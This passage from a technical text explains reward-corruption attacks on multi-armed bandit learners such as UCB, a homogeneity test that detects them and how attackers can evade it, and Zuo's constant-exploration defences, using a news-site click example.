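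### Testing whether an arm's rewards are consistent

Detection needs no clean data. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, proposed a test of homogeneity, which checks whether all of an arm's rewards could come from one distribution. After n plays of an arm, the learner records the interval

average ± β(n),

where β is the confidence width from Liu and Shroff's attack. Without an attack, an arm's intervals almost always all contain its true mean, so they have a point in common. If an arm's intervals ever stop sharing a point, the learner raises an alarm. The probability of a false alarm over the whole run is at most δ, the failure probability built into β.

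This test often detects Jun and colleagues' attack because the attack leaves each arm's first reward unchanged and then lowers the average far below it. In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, the test detected the attack with high probability, and usually early.

To avoid detection, the attacker must keep an arm's average above

first reward − β(1) − β(n).

As n grows, this floor approaches the first reward minus β(1). If the first arm played starts more than β(1) above the target's mean, the attacker cannot keep it below the target for long by lowering its rewards. They have to raise the target's rewards in nearly every round instead. Wang and colleagues proved that against UCB, an undetected attacker with total corruption C gets at most about

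3C / (first reward − target's mean − β(1))

plays of the target, once C is large enough for this term to dominate.

For two arms with a gap of 1, noise σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, β(1) is about 0.31. If the better arm's first reward equals its mean, an attacker needs total corruption of at least about 230,000 to take over undetected across a million rounds, whereas Zuo's attack on the same problem used 2.4.

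### How an attacker stays hidden

Wang and colleagues describe an attack that passes the test when the first arm's opening reward is less than β(1) above the target's mean. The first time the learner plays each other non-target arm, the attacker subtracts enough to put its reward well below the first arm's. The attacker then subtracts the same amount on every later play of that arm, so its rewards look like those of an honest arm with a lower mean. The attacker keeps the first arm's average reward at the lowest level the test allows.

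This attack costs order log T, compared with about √(log T) for the best attacks that ignore detection. A hidden attacker cannot push the first arm as far down and has only the margin

m = β(1) − (first reward − target's mean),

so UCB returns to the first arm up to about 9σ² log T / m² times. With σ = 0.1 and a million rounds, that is about 38 plays for a margin of 0.18 and about 960 for a margin of 0.036.

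The high minimum of 230,000 depends on the first reward the learner sees. Wang and colleagues assume nobody controls that reward, but a strong attacker could lower it too. In their model, means have no lower limit, so the attacker cannot know in round 1 how far to lower it. On the news site, click rates cannot fall below zero, so the attacker knows that zero is low enough. If they erase every click on A and B from the first showing onward, both averages stay at zero and all the intervals overlap. The attack then passes the test with no extra corruption.

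The test protects the site better against an attacker who arrives late. Suppose A has had 1,000 honest showings and its average is 30%. With δ = 0.05, an attacker who starts then cannot bring the average below about 17% by the 10,000th showing without raising an alarm, and 17% is still well above C's 10%.

The test adds nothing to the site's regret until the alarm sounds. Wang and colleagues leave open what the learner should do next. Restarting the estimates, one option they mention, would give the attacker another first reward to corrupt. The test also assumes that uncorrupted rewards keep the same distribution, so an article that goes out of date could look like one under attack. It also doesn't protect every learner with logarithmic clean regret. Wang and colleagues constructed one that an attacker can always take over undetected, with high probability, at an attack cost of order log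 T.

### Exploring at a constant rate

Zuo replaced low regret with a weaker goal. An algorithm has a competitive ratio of 1 − ε if its total true reward satisfies

reward ≥ (1 − ε) · T·μ* − o(T).

Sublinear regret requires the average loss per round to approach zero as T grows, whereas a competitive ratio allows the learner to keep losing a fixed share of the best possible reward. With ε = 0.06, the news site may lose 18,000 of its 300,000 clicks in every million visits, plus a smaller term. The guarantee also does not prevent an attacker from promoting an article with a 29% click rate, since showing only that article would bring in 97% of the clicks that A would.

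Zuo assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 before and after alteration, and that C is sublinear in T. The attacker is strong and the learner does not know C. No single learner can guarantee sublinear regret against every such attacker, because the learner's regret without an attack limits how much corruption an attack needs. Zuo's algorithms can achieve any competitive ratio below 1.

The first, the smoothed myopic response, plays each arm other than the current leader with a constant probability ρ = ε/K and otherwise plays the leader. This is essentially ε-greedy without the shrinking schedule. After t rounds, every arm has been played at least about ρt/2 times, whatever the attacker has done, so corruption C can shift an arm's average reward by at most 2C/(ρt). Once t exceeds 16C/(ρΔ) and sampling error is small, an arm with gap Δ can no longer lead. An attacker with a sublinear budget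 can therefore mislead the learner only temporarily.

Zuo simulated two arms with means of 0.5 and 0.2 over 100,000 rounds. The attacker erased the better arm's rewards until a budget of 1,000 ran out. With more exploration, the learner found the better arm sooner but lost more reward in the long run. The table shows this trade-off, calculated from average rewards. The better arm needs about 3,300 plays to recover its lead: 2,000 to exhaust the attacker's budget and 1,300 to raise its average back above 0.2.

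| Exploration probability ρ | Rounds until the better arm leads | Loss under attack | Loss with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | More than 100,000 | 29,400 | 600 |
| 0.05 | 67,000 | 19,500 | 1,500 |
| 0.1 | 33,000 | 11,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.2 | 17,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 |

To mislead the learner for the whole run, an attacker needs corruption of order ρΔT, which is proportional to T. On the news site with ρ = 0.02, the site shows A to about 20,000 of a million visitors even when another article leads. To promote C, the attacker must then erase about 4,000 clicks on A and 2,000 on B. The same attack on UCB erases at most about 5,500 clicks, so the defence adds almost no protection at this horizon. At a billion visitors, the attacker must erase about 6 million clicks, compared with at most 8,300 against UCB. When nobody attacks, the defence loses the site 6,000 clicks per million visits.

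Zuo's second algorithm, the quantal response, comes from economic models of imperfect decision-makers. It plays each arm with a probability proportional to

exp(λ · average of the arm / highest average),

so it explores close rivals more than poor ones. Every arm keeps a probability of at least 1/(K·e^λ), and the proof then proceeds as before. But this floor can be extremely low. The algorithm sets λ = 2 log K/ε, which is about 37 for three articles and ε = 0.06, and the proof uses an even larger value. If an attacker erases A's clicks from the start, the site shows A with a probability below one in 10^16. The guarantee is correct as T goes to infinity, but it offers no protection over a million visits or a billion.
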